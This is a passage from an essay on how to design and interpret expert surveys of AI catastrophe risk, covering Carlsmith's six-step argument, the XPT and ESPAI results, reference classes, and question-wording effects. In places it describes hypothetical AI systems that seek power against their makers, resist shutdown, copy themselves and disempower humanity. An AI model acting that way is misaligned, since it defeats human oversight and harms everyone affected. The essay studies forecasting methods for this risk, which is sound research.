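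A fixed deadline also excludes any catastrophe that happens after it. Someone who expects HLMI in 2095 and a catastrophe ten years later should answer "almost zero" to a question about catastrophe by 2100. A designer who wants to know how dangerous HLMI would be can instead ask about the twenty years after it arrives, whenever that is.

### Whether society responds

A forecast of catastrophe takes into account what the respondent expects people to do to prevent it. A respondent who thinks AI is very dangerous may still give a low probability because they expect a frightening accident to lead to strict laws. A legislator would be wrong to take that number as evidence that no new laws are needed, since it is low partly because the respondent expected legislators to act.

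The alternative is to ask for the risk under present policy, meaning the probability of catastrophe if the laws and company practices in force on the day of the survey never change. In an invented example, an expert puts this risk at 20 per cent and the risk under strict controls at 2 per cent, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that governments will impose those controls. The expert's forecast is

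0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 20% = 14.6%

The expert publishes a warning, and governments believe it. The chance of strict controls rises to 80 per cent and the overall forecast falls to 5.6 per cent, but the risk under present policy is still 20 per cent because the warning did not change the technology. Such forecasts are called self-defeating. If no catastrophe follows, critics may say the expert was wrong to raise the alarm, even though the warning may have prevented one.

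An accident, unlike a published warning, can also reveal something about the technology. Suppose an AI system does serious damage, and the expert raises the risk under present policy to 30 per cent and the risk under strict controls to 3 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of strict controls, the forecast is 8.4 per cent, which is lower than the original 14.6 per cent even though the expert now thinks AI is more dangerous. Anyone comparing only the forecasts from the two surveys would conclude that the expert had become less worried about AI.

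Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how people would respond to AI accidents. Carlsmith thinks serious failures could lead to product recalls, laws and international agreements, just as nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Soares replies that the coronavirus pandemic was a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts that governments will not even ban gain-of-function research, which is risky research on viruses. He also doubts that there will be many warnings, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith finds the pandemic example fairly compelling, but still expects an extreme worldwide backlash if a rogue AI killed 50 million people. If a survey asks only for the total probability of catastrophe, its results cannot show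 whether experts disagree about the political response or about the technology.

Designers who specify what policy respondents should assume need to choose it carefully. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) told a lecture audience to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which they say may have pushed the estimates up. Present policy is a different assumption because it already includes some intervention. It is also hard to imagine present policy lasting for decades, because respondents must picture governments doing nothing new after repeated disasters. For a long period, respondents may find it easier to imagine two or three named policies and give a probability under each.

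### Carlsmith's six steps

A designer can bring out more of these assumptions by breaking the catastrophe into steps and asking for the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this for one route to catastrophe. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Multiplying his probabilities for the six steps gives about 5 per cent. The last column shows the median estimates, as of May 2023, of superforecasters who considered the same steps for the forecasting company Good Judgment.

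| Step, by 2070, given the steps above it | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
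| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's 5 per cent is an unconditional figure for 2070. If his first step is taken as given, so that such systems are feasible by then, the risk is about 8 per cent. The 5 per cent covers only AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions, so it excludes human misuse. He would have added a point or two for similar scenarios that do not fit every step. The figure also allows for society's response, since he doubts the fourth step partly because people may heed earlier failures.

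He treated the number as tentative. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind, and putting low or high values into every step gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The report still lists the old figures for the six steps, so it doesn't show which of them had changed, even though showing this is the main use of a chain of steps.

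Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, with a median of about 3 per cent. Open Philanthropy had sought them out, so they do not represent any wider group, but their answers show that people can reach the same overall probability from very different estimates of the steps. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave 2 per cent overall. Wallace gave the first step, that such systems become feasible, 10 per cent and the trillion-dollar damage 95 per cent, while the engineer gave them 90 and 10 per cent. News that such systems had become feasible should therefore raise Wallace's overall probability much more than the engineer's.

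The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the rest. Part of the disagreement was about values, so evidence about AI would not settle it. The superforecasters gave only a 40 per cent chance that a permanent and unintended loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe.

The estimates also depended heavily on the kind of AI named in the condition. These superforecasters gave Carlsmith's systems an 80 per cent chance by 2070, but "artificial general intelligence" only 40 per cent by the same year. They put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 through his six steps at 1 per cent. Assuming general intelligence by 2070, they put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 at 6 per cent. The two questions differ in their deadline, the kind of AI and whether its arrival is assumed, but a journalist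 could truthfully quote either figure as the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI.

### The objection to long chains

Splitting an event into more steps does not change the estimate if every conditional probability is right, but Soares argues that in practice it makes the estimate too low. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they avoid probabilities near 100 per cent and give each step something closer to 50 per cent. With *n* steps, the product then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it reflects the method more than the evidence.

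People may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. If the first three of Carlsmith's steps came true, the world would look much more like the one pessimists describe, and the later steps should become far more likely. Soares adds that it is arbitrary to break catastrophe, rather than survival, into a chain of required steps. One could say that humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these steps, which he offers as an illustration and not as his own view, gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

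Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection, and replied to the rest in notes on Soares's comments. He argues that some events do need several things to go wrong, and that asking for one number can hide this. His example is a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He also rewrote his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He denies that humanity needs all three things in the survival chain. If it had a 20 per cent chance of surviving when at least one was missing, its total chance would be 38 per cent instead of 22.5.

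Carlsmith is right that a chain is not an error in itself, and his reply to the survival chain is convincing. But he acknowledges that he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so his three-step version is weak evidence that length didn't matter. Soares tried both lengths on himself and got 77 per cent from three steps and 69 per cent from six, a modest drop, but he was on his guard against it. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave six figures that multiply to 44 per cent but put the overall risk at 65 per cent. Most of the other reviewers' totals match their products, so they probably just multiplied, and we can't tell from their answers whether a direct estimate would have been higher.

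The superforecasters' medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their median for the whole. This gap may support Soares, but part of it may be a statistical artefact, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's own product. A split-ballot experiment that gave random groups one, three or six steps would be a much better test. Listing alternative routes to catastrophe and adding up their probabilities will probably produce the opposite bias, because of the unpacking effect.

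### When to use a chain

Six careful conditional judgments are too much to ask for in a large 15-minute survey. A single probability with a date is enough to learn whether many researchers regard the risk as serious, or to compare this year's answers with last year's. A chain of conditional questions suits a small panel with time to think, especially when the purpose is to find out why its members disagree or which later events should change their minds. The designer should ask for the overall probability first and the steps afterwards, multiply each panellist's answers to the steps, and publish the product alongside the overall estimate. If the two differ, the designer can ask the panellist to explain the difference before revising either.

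Most surveys would do well with a short version that separates the arrival of advanced AI from its consequences. After defining HLMI and the catastrophe, it could ask:

1. What is the probability that HLMI will exist by 31 December 2100?
2. If it does, what is the probability of the catastrophe by that date?
3. If it does not, what is the probability of a catastrophe from other AI by that date?

The instructions should tell respondents to account for whatever they expect governments and companies to do, including in response to accidents. The first formula in this section then turns each person's three answers into an unconditional forecast, and the second answer gives the conditional figure directly. If the survey is meant to inform a decision about regulation, it can also repeat the second question and ask respondents to assume that current laws and company practices don't change.

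## Making the reference class explicit

A respondent who understands the event, the deadline and the conditions still needs a starting number, which in ordinary forecasting is usually a frequency. To estimate how likely a new restaurant is to close within a year, for example, a forecaster can look up what share of new restaurants close that soon, then adjust for the cook and the location. Forecasters call the set of comparable cases the reference class and the event's frequency in that set the base rate. People choose very different reference classes for AI catastrophe, and if a survey collects only final probabilities, its readers can't tell which ones respondents used.

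### Why no class is the right one

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Any individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Men of fifty, smokers and marathon runners each have their own death rate, and nothing about a man who belongs to all three classes determines which rate is his.

In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as frequency, recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule often doesn't settle which class to use. An insurer may have good statistics for smokers and for runners but none for smokers who run. The narrowest class that contains an AI catastrophe contains only that event, which has not happened, so it provides no statistics.

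In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief. They can allow any coherent probability, but then their theory gives a forecaster no guidance. If they want beliefs to fit the evidence, they must say which similar cases count as evidence. Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. A man who smokes and runs has one probability of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and he may have no unconditional probability of dying.

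### Four places to start

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) estimate the chance that a natural event will end humanity in the next century, based on the fact that none has in the past 10,000 years. They use Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events with a short record or none. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts its probability on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With each century as a trial, 100 centuries without an extinction give 1/102, or about 1 per cent. They call this application naive and treat the result as an upper limit.

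The table applies the same rule to other classes. Only the first row is theirs, and the count of ten technologies is invented.

| Class of cases | Human extinctions so far | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| The past 100 centuries | 0 in 100 | 1% per century |
| The past 3,000 centuries, roughly the age of our species | 0 in 3,000 | 0.03% per century |
| Ten technologies that people feared | 0 in 10 | 8% per technology |
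| Species that met a more capable one | Not applicable | Depends on the species counted |
| Centuries shared with AI more capable than people | 0 in 0 | 50% per century |

The 1 per cent estimate is for natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Critch and Krueger use it to argue that if humanity dies out within a century, human activity will almost certainly be responsible. It is therefore a poor starting point for estimating the risk from AI, although a respondent who thinks "we have always survived so far" is relying on a similar estimate. Our record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to observe human extinction afterwards.

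The class of feared technologies has a similar record. Rosenberg and colleagues found sceptics of AI risk citing Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. There is no agreed list of such technologies, and the estimate depends on which ones are counted. A list of a hundred past scares would give about 1 per cent. A list limited to technologies able to kill most of humanity might contain only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which would give 25 per cent.

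The worried participants in the same study started with what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The extinction rate is high if the reference class is large mammals and very low if it also includes insects. One sceptic asked who would try to hunt down every cockroach. A worried participant answered that an AI need not hate humans, since people reshaped most of the planet's surface to suit themselves without hating the animals that lived there.

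Finally, AI more capable than people may have no precedent. Laplace's rule then gives 50 per cent, which reflects only the rule's assumption that every possible frequency is equally likely before any trials. In practice, people who see no precedent mostly set base rates aside and reason about how such systems would behave. Sceptics can respond by choosing a reference class for that reasoning and asking how often similar arguments have been right. One worried participant, asked for the sceptics' best points, wrote that arguments with many steps, vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong.

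### What the XPT did

The Forecasting Research Institute has published two conflicting counts of the XPT's participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The first must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI by 2100. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general.

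Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, later worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling on their final numbers. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and paid for persuasive written explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the longest-range questions, so they paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

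The median probability given for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75 per cent among general existential-risk experts, 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 per cent among AI experts and 2.13 per cent among superforecasters. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), the XPT's lead author recalled the AI extinction figures as 1 and 6 per cent. Those are the medians for extinction from all causes, so they need correcting when the interview is cited.

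The groups were small, with 29 AI experts and 15 general existential-risk experts answering the AI question. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for extinction from all causes still look narrow. According to a comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the upper end is about twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for most experts and five times for the general existential-risk experts. These intervals describe the uncertainty in each group's median, not how much its members disagreed, and they can be narrow partly because many people chose the same round numbers. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest. All but two of the AI experts gave answers between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty.

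### Why the argument did not close the gap

Participants blamed some of the deadlock on the format. Commenting on the same announcement, one recalled being on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another thought strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, which meant many of the people best placed to explain AI risk were not there at the end.

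Karger and colleagues think the participants' psychology mattered too. They argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future, but is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. Nobody would soon be able to check their forecasts for 2100 against the outcome. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most convinced of the risk from AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

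The lack of movement is weak evidence for this account, because people who start with different probabilities can agree about what new evidence shows and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1 per cent and a worried specialist at 25 per cent, and both agree that a new finding is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each should then triple their odds, which takes the sceptic to 0.3 per cent and the specialist to 50. The gap between them doubles, from about 25 percentage points to about 50. The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts is better evidence of motivated thinking, though a person who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also forecast an ordinary 2024 and an alarming 2100.

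Forecasting records also gave neither side a reason to defer to the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on the short-run questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

### Whether different classes explain it

The follow-up study of sceptics and worried participants corrected most of the format's faults. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls between members of opposing groups, and the sceptics questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case much as its supporters would have. Yet the sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their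 estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI from governments and the public rather than to the discussion.

Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether the groups expected different things to happen soon. They asked for forecasts on 33 possible developments, almost all by 2030, and for the probability of catastrophe if each one occurred. The groups would move closest together on learning whether independent evaluators had found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, this would close the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators did find these abilities, the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

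So the starting points may have mattered, and what participants wrote suggests that they did. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction improbable from the outset. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that a species which had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would suddenly end, while the worried group applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they were. One worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared, which is a direct example of a base rate changing a forecast, though only one person's.

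The researchers did not assign anyone a reference class, so they could only observe which ones people mentioned. We cannot tell from the quotations whether a sceptic started from Y2K and concluded that the risk is low, or already thought the risk was low and cited Y2K to explain why.

Other XPT results suggest that the choice of comparison for AI cannot fully explain the disagreement. People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which have nothing to do with cleverer species displacing others. Measured as a ratio, the gap between specialists and superforecasters was about as large for nuclear extinction as for AI. Nuclear experts' median was 0.55 per cent and superforecasters' was 0.074 per cent, a factor of 7, compared with a factor of 8 for AI. The usual statement that the groups disagreed most about AI is true in percentage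 points, because the AI probabilities were higher.

Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how far they trust regulators to cope. Who takes part may also matter. About 42 per cent of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which prioritises threats to humanity's survival, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The groups in the later study also differed in how much they trusted AI safety researchers. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast if several prominent researchers had halved theirs, but for the worried group this was among the most informative developments.

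Different reference classes are therefore a plausible part of the explanation, and probably an important one for some people, but nobody yet knows how large.

### Earlier estimates as a reference class

A survey can also supply a reference class itself. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were 5 per cent, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05 per cent. A respondent with no settled view could treat this list as a reference class of expert opinions and give an answer near the middle.

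Critics of the XPT object that the AI experts' median of 3 per cent is suspiciously close to these figures. One participant, whose own estimate was 22 per cent, thought many others had taken the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 per cent as the pessimists' position and had not wanted to look more extreme. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and put in their own numbers.

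The superforecasters read the same list and their median was 0.38 per cent, so the material did not pull everyone to 5 per cent. The critics reply that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors. That may be true, but if medians near the listed estimates and medians far below them both support the objection, it is hard to refute with the XPT's data. The AI experts may also have been close to 5 per cent before they read the material, since many of them would have known the earlier estimates or helped to produce them.

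Moving towards earlier estimates can also be reasonable, because the answers of seven people who have studied a question are evidence. But it is a mistake to treat them as seven independent measurements of the same thing. Several came from people who read and cite one another, and not all of them concerned extinction. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, so a forecaster who started from it when estimating extinction risk should have adjusted it downwards.

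All the participants had the same material, so a comparison within the XPT cannot settle the question. The experiment on the public that changed the examples and the response format together cannot settle it either. A split-ballot experiment with five versions could:

- One group sees no number.
- Two groups see a number that the computer has openly drawn at random, 5 per cent for one and 0.05 per cent for the other, and say whether their own probability is higher or lower before giving it.
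- Two groups do the same with 5 or 0.05 per cent presented, truthfully, as an earlier forecaster's estimate.

If the random numbers shift the answers, that is anchoring, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. If the numbers from forecasters shift them further, respondents are also treating the estimates as evidence. Comparison with the group that saw no number shows whether 5 raises answers, 0.05 lowers them, or both.

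Such an experiment needs far more people than the XPT had. Suppose individual answers typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, which is a standard deviation of 1 on a base-ten logarithmic scale. A designer would then need about 175 people in each group, or 875 for all five, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a twofold shift between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 2023 wave of ESPAI had more than enough respondents for this.

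### How to ask

The simplest step is to ask respondents which past cases they had in mind. An open question such as "Which past events or developments, if any, did you compare this with?" takes a minute and can come after respondents give their probability. The XPT and the later study collected written reasons, which are the source of the comparisons with cockroaches and large mammals. Neither study had a comparison group that gave no reasons, so we cannot tell from their results whether explaining a forecast changes it.

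A more demanding version asks for a base rate as well as a final probability. Suppose one researcher starts from a base rate of 0.1 per cent and ends at 1 per cent, while another starts at 50 per cent and ends at 10 per cent. The second is more worried, but what they know about AI has lowered their estimate, while the first researcher's has risen. A survey that collected only the final figures would miss this, and a reader might suppose that the second researcher had seen more alarming evidence.

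Some experimental evidence suggests that asking for the base rate first improves accuracy. Chang and colleagues, in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), reported that less than an hour of training improved geopolitical forecasts by 6 to 11 per cent compared with an untrained control group. The training taught forecasters to look for comparison classes, but it also taught several other techniques, and the experiment did not separate their effects. The forecasts were on questions that would soon be resolved, for which useful frequencies often exist. It is uncertain whether the benefit would carry over to a question where Laplace's rule can produce anything from 0.03 to 50 per cent.

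Whether to ask for the probability or the base rate first should depend on what the designer wants to know. A base-rate question may change the belief it is meant to explain, and the respondent's first probability may become an anchor. To measure what researchers currently think, a survey should ask for the probability first. If the aim is a considered forecast from a small panel, the base-rate question can come before the final forecast, provided that the organisers record an initial answer before anyone sees that question.

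The third option is to supply the comparison and randomise which one respondents read. One group reads a short paragraph about species that humans displaced, another reads about technologies that people feared and survived, and a third reads nothing. The 2023 study lacked this direct test. If the first two groups gave similar answers, different reference classes would explain little of the disagreement, at least among people willing to consider a new one. A tenfold difference would mean that anyone quoting the survey needs to know which paragraph the respondents had read. The two paragraphs should be equally long and vivid, and the headline estimate should come from the group that read neither.

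Survey organisers who want to show respondents earlier estimates should record a first answer before showing them, then let respondents revise it. Each estimate should appear with its event, date and conditions, so that nobody confuses the probability of existential catastrophe by 2120 with that of extinction by 2100. The organisers should publish both answers, since the change between them measures how much the earlier estimates influenced respondents.

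## Wording the question

Respondents may answer two questions about the same catastrophe differently because of the wording. ESPAI's organisers tested this in 2023 by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of the question about extinction or comparable disempowerment. The general version asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause it. Another version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version. The table shows Grace and colleagues' published results.

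| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 100-year version describes a narrower event than the general version, so its answers should be no higher, and they were lower. The loss-of-control version also describes a narrower event, since it seems to leave out deliberate misuse of AI, but its median was twice that of the general version. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups' answers are inconsistent with each other.

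### Testing the difference

Chance could have produced some of the gap, since different people answered each version. The usual test divides the difference between two shares by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary from one random assignment to another:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their sizes, and *p* is the share in the two groups combined. For the loss-of-control and general versions, *z* is 0.04/0.024, or about 1.7. If the wording had no effect, a gap of at least this size in either direction would occur about 9 times in 100.

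The median exaggerates the difference because so many people answer 5 or 10 per cent. Slightly fewer than half the people given the general version answered 10 per cent or more, so the median was 5, while slightly more than half did in the loss-of-control version, so the median was 10. If two in every hundred people in the loss-of-control group had written 5 instead of 10, the two medians would probably have been the same.

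In one passage Grace and colleagues describe these as the shares of people who gave "greater than" 10 per cent, but in their abstract they write "at least". Only "at least" fits the medians, because if 51 per cent of the loss-of-control group had given more than 10 per cent, that group's median would have been above 10 per cent.

The means are stronger evidence that the wording mattered. They differ by 3.2 percentage points (*z* ≈ 2.7), a difference that chance would produce less than once in a hundred trials. The 2022 survey found a similar difference, with means of 15.7 and 20.5 per cent and medians of 5 and 10, though only about 150 people answered each version. Pooling the two years gives a difference of about 3.5 points (*z* ≈ 3.2). The loss-of-control wording therefore probably raises answers, but by about a fifth on average rather than by a factor of two.

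The 100-year version shows the opposite pattern, differing from the general version with a *z* of about 2.5 for the shares but only 1.7 for the means. An analyst looking only at shares would conclude that the deadline mattered and the named cause might not, while one looking only at means would conclude the reverse. Designers should therefore choose the statistic before they see the answers.

Limiting the question to a century reduced the mean by only about a ninth. Respondents may expect nearly all the risk to come within a hundred years, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

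AI Impacts reasons that the general risk must be at least as high as any narrower one, so if every version of the question has a median of at least 5 per cent, researchers as a whole put the general risk at 5 per cent or more. But the same reasoning, applied to the loss-of-control version alone, would put the general risk at 10 per cent or more, whereas the group asked the general question gave a median of 5 per cent. The inference works only if the groups' answers are consistent with each other. It is therefore much safer to say that the typical researcher gives at least 5 per cent, which every version supports, than to combine the versions into a more exact estimate.

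### Why naming a cause can raise an answer

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself. A description *A* brings some amount of evidence to mind, which they called its support, *s*(*A*). The judged probability that *A* is true rather than an alternative *B* is then

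*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Suppose that *A* covers two separate possibilities, *A*₁ and *A*₂, without mentioning either. Naming them reminds people of evidence they would have overlooked, so

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments on the unpacking effect, students judged the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Their mean answer was 58 per cent, but the mean answers for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73 per cent.

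The formula also allows one part to seem more likely than the whole. Suppose "AI ends humanity" has a support of 1 and "AI does not end humanity" has a support of 19, so the judged probability of extinction is 1/20, or 5 per cent. Suppose also that the words "humans cannot control AI" remind a respondent of stories and arguments that "AI advances" did not, so the narrower event has a support of 1.5. If the support for survival stays at 19, the narrower event's judged probability is 1.5/20.5, or about 7 per cent.

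The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it on 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric means, a type of average that suits small probabilities, were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The analysts probably found a break in relations hard to imagine unless the question gave a reason for one.

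In this experiment, as in ESPAI, separate groups of professionals estimated the probability of a rare event with or without a named cause. However, naming a cause does not always raise estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that naming typical examples of a category left people's probability judgments about the same, and that naming unusual examples lowered them. A survey question that mentioned only an obscure route to extinction might therefore get lower estimates than the general question.

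ESPAI's result may also have a simpler explanation: some respondents may have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" for granted and estimated only how likely it was to end in extinction. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI at 40 per cent, and the chance of extinction if so at 25 per cent. The correct answer is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 per cent, but a researcher who took the inability for granted would answer 25 per cent. That researcher would have misunderstood the question rather than misjudged the probabilities.

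A designer could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning four versions:

- The general question.
- The general question with "including through a loss of human control over AI" added, which leaves the event unchanged.
- A question about the probability that humans will be unable to control advanced AI *and* that this will cause the catastrophe.
- ESPAI's original loss-of-control question.

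If the second version gets higher answers than the first, mentioning the cause is enough to raise them. If the fourth gets higher answers than the third, some people are probably taking the loss of control for granted. With answers as varied as ESPAI's, each group would need about 900 people, more than ESPAI's loss-of-control group had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.2 points between two means.

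### Tasks and occupations

The gap between ESPAI's forecasts for all tasks (HLMI) and for all occupations ("full automation of labor") is much larger. The two dates should be close together, but in the 2023 survey the forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The corresponding years were 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, and 2061 and 2138 in the 2016 survey.

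The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap in 2023 must come mostly from the questions rather than the respondents. But the questions differed in several ways, and the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The forecast for occupations reached 10 per cent in 2037. The forecast for tasks reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047, so in 2037 it was probably near 30 per cent. Disruption alone would reduce 30 per cent to 10 only if respondents thought there was a two-thirds chance that, within 14 years, something would set science back badly enough to prevent full automation, and few AI researchers are likely to have believed that.

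The earlier questions are a more plausible cause. Before estimating when machines could take over all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, most often one in computing, mathematics or science. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. In this case, thinking about particular occupations would make full automation seem further away, because machines would have to master every one of them.

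Based on testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have understood the two definitions differently. Respondents may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Some may also have given the date when they expected employers to replace workers, although both definitions concerned only whether machines could do the work. If so, part of the gap reflects a difference in what respondents thought they were forecasting.

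Many questions about catastrophe ask respondents to assume that very capable AI exists, so how it is defined can affect their answers. A researcher told to assume HLMI may imagine it arriving in the 2040s, while one told to assume full automation of labour may imagine the next century, with much more time for safety research. The second could reasonably give a lower probability of catastrophe, even if the survey's designer considered the two conditions equivalent.

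### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI's other large effect came from its answer format. The 50 per cent point for HLMI was 34 years away when respondents were given fixed years and 17 years away when they were given fixed probabilities. This appears at first to be purely a framing effect.

The fixed-probability format asks when the chance that HLMI has arrived will reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, which suggests that it will eventually reach 90 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that HLMI will never arrive cannot truthfully name a year for 90 per cent. ESPAI's respondents could write "never", which the analysts replaced with 100 million years, but the question may still have encouraged people to name a date.

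The analysis may also have contributed. The fixed-years half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. If someone answered 5, 15 and 35 per cent, their probability would reach 50 per cent only after the last date on the form, in a year that depends on the curve the analysts fit to the three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves both require judgment. So the exact figures of 34 and 17 years depend partly on choices made after the survey.

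In a later survey, in May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning that it would feel like something to be them (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Researchers in the fixed-date group gave median probabilities of 1 per cent for 2024, 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. In the fixed-probability group, the median years were 2030 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for 50 per cent and 2100 for 90 per cent.

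The median answers for 2100 therefore imply a probability of 70 per cent in one format and 90 per cent in the other. Yet Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in the year when the probability reached 50 per cent. They estimated that year by fitting a curve to each person's answers, using more flexible curves than ESPAI's, and their test combined the researchers' answers with those of a sample of the American public. The researchers' average probabilities show how both results can be true.

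| By the year | Fixed dates | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2080 | 61% | 70% |

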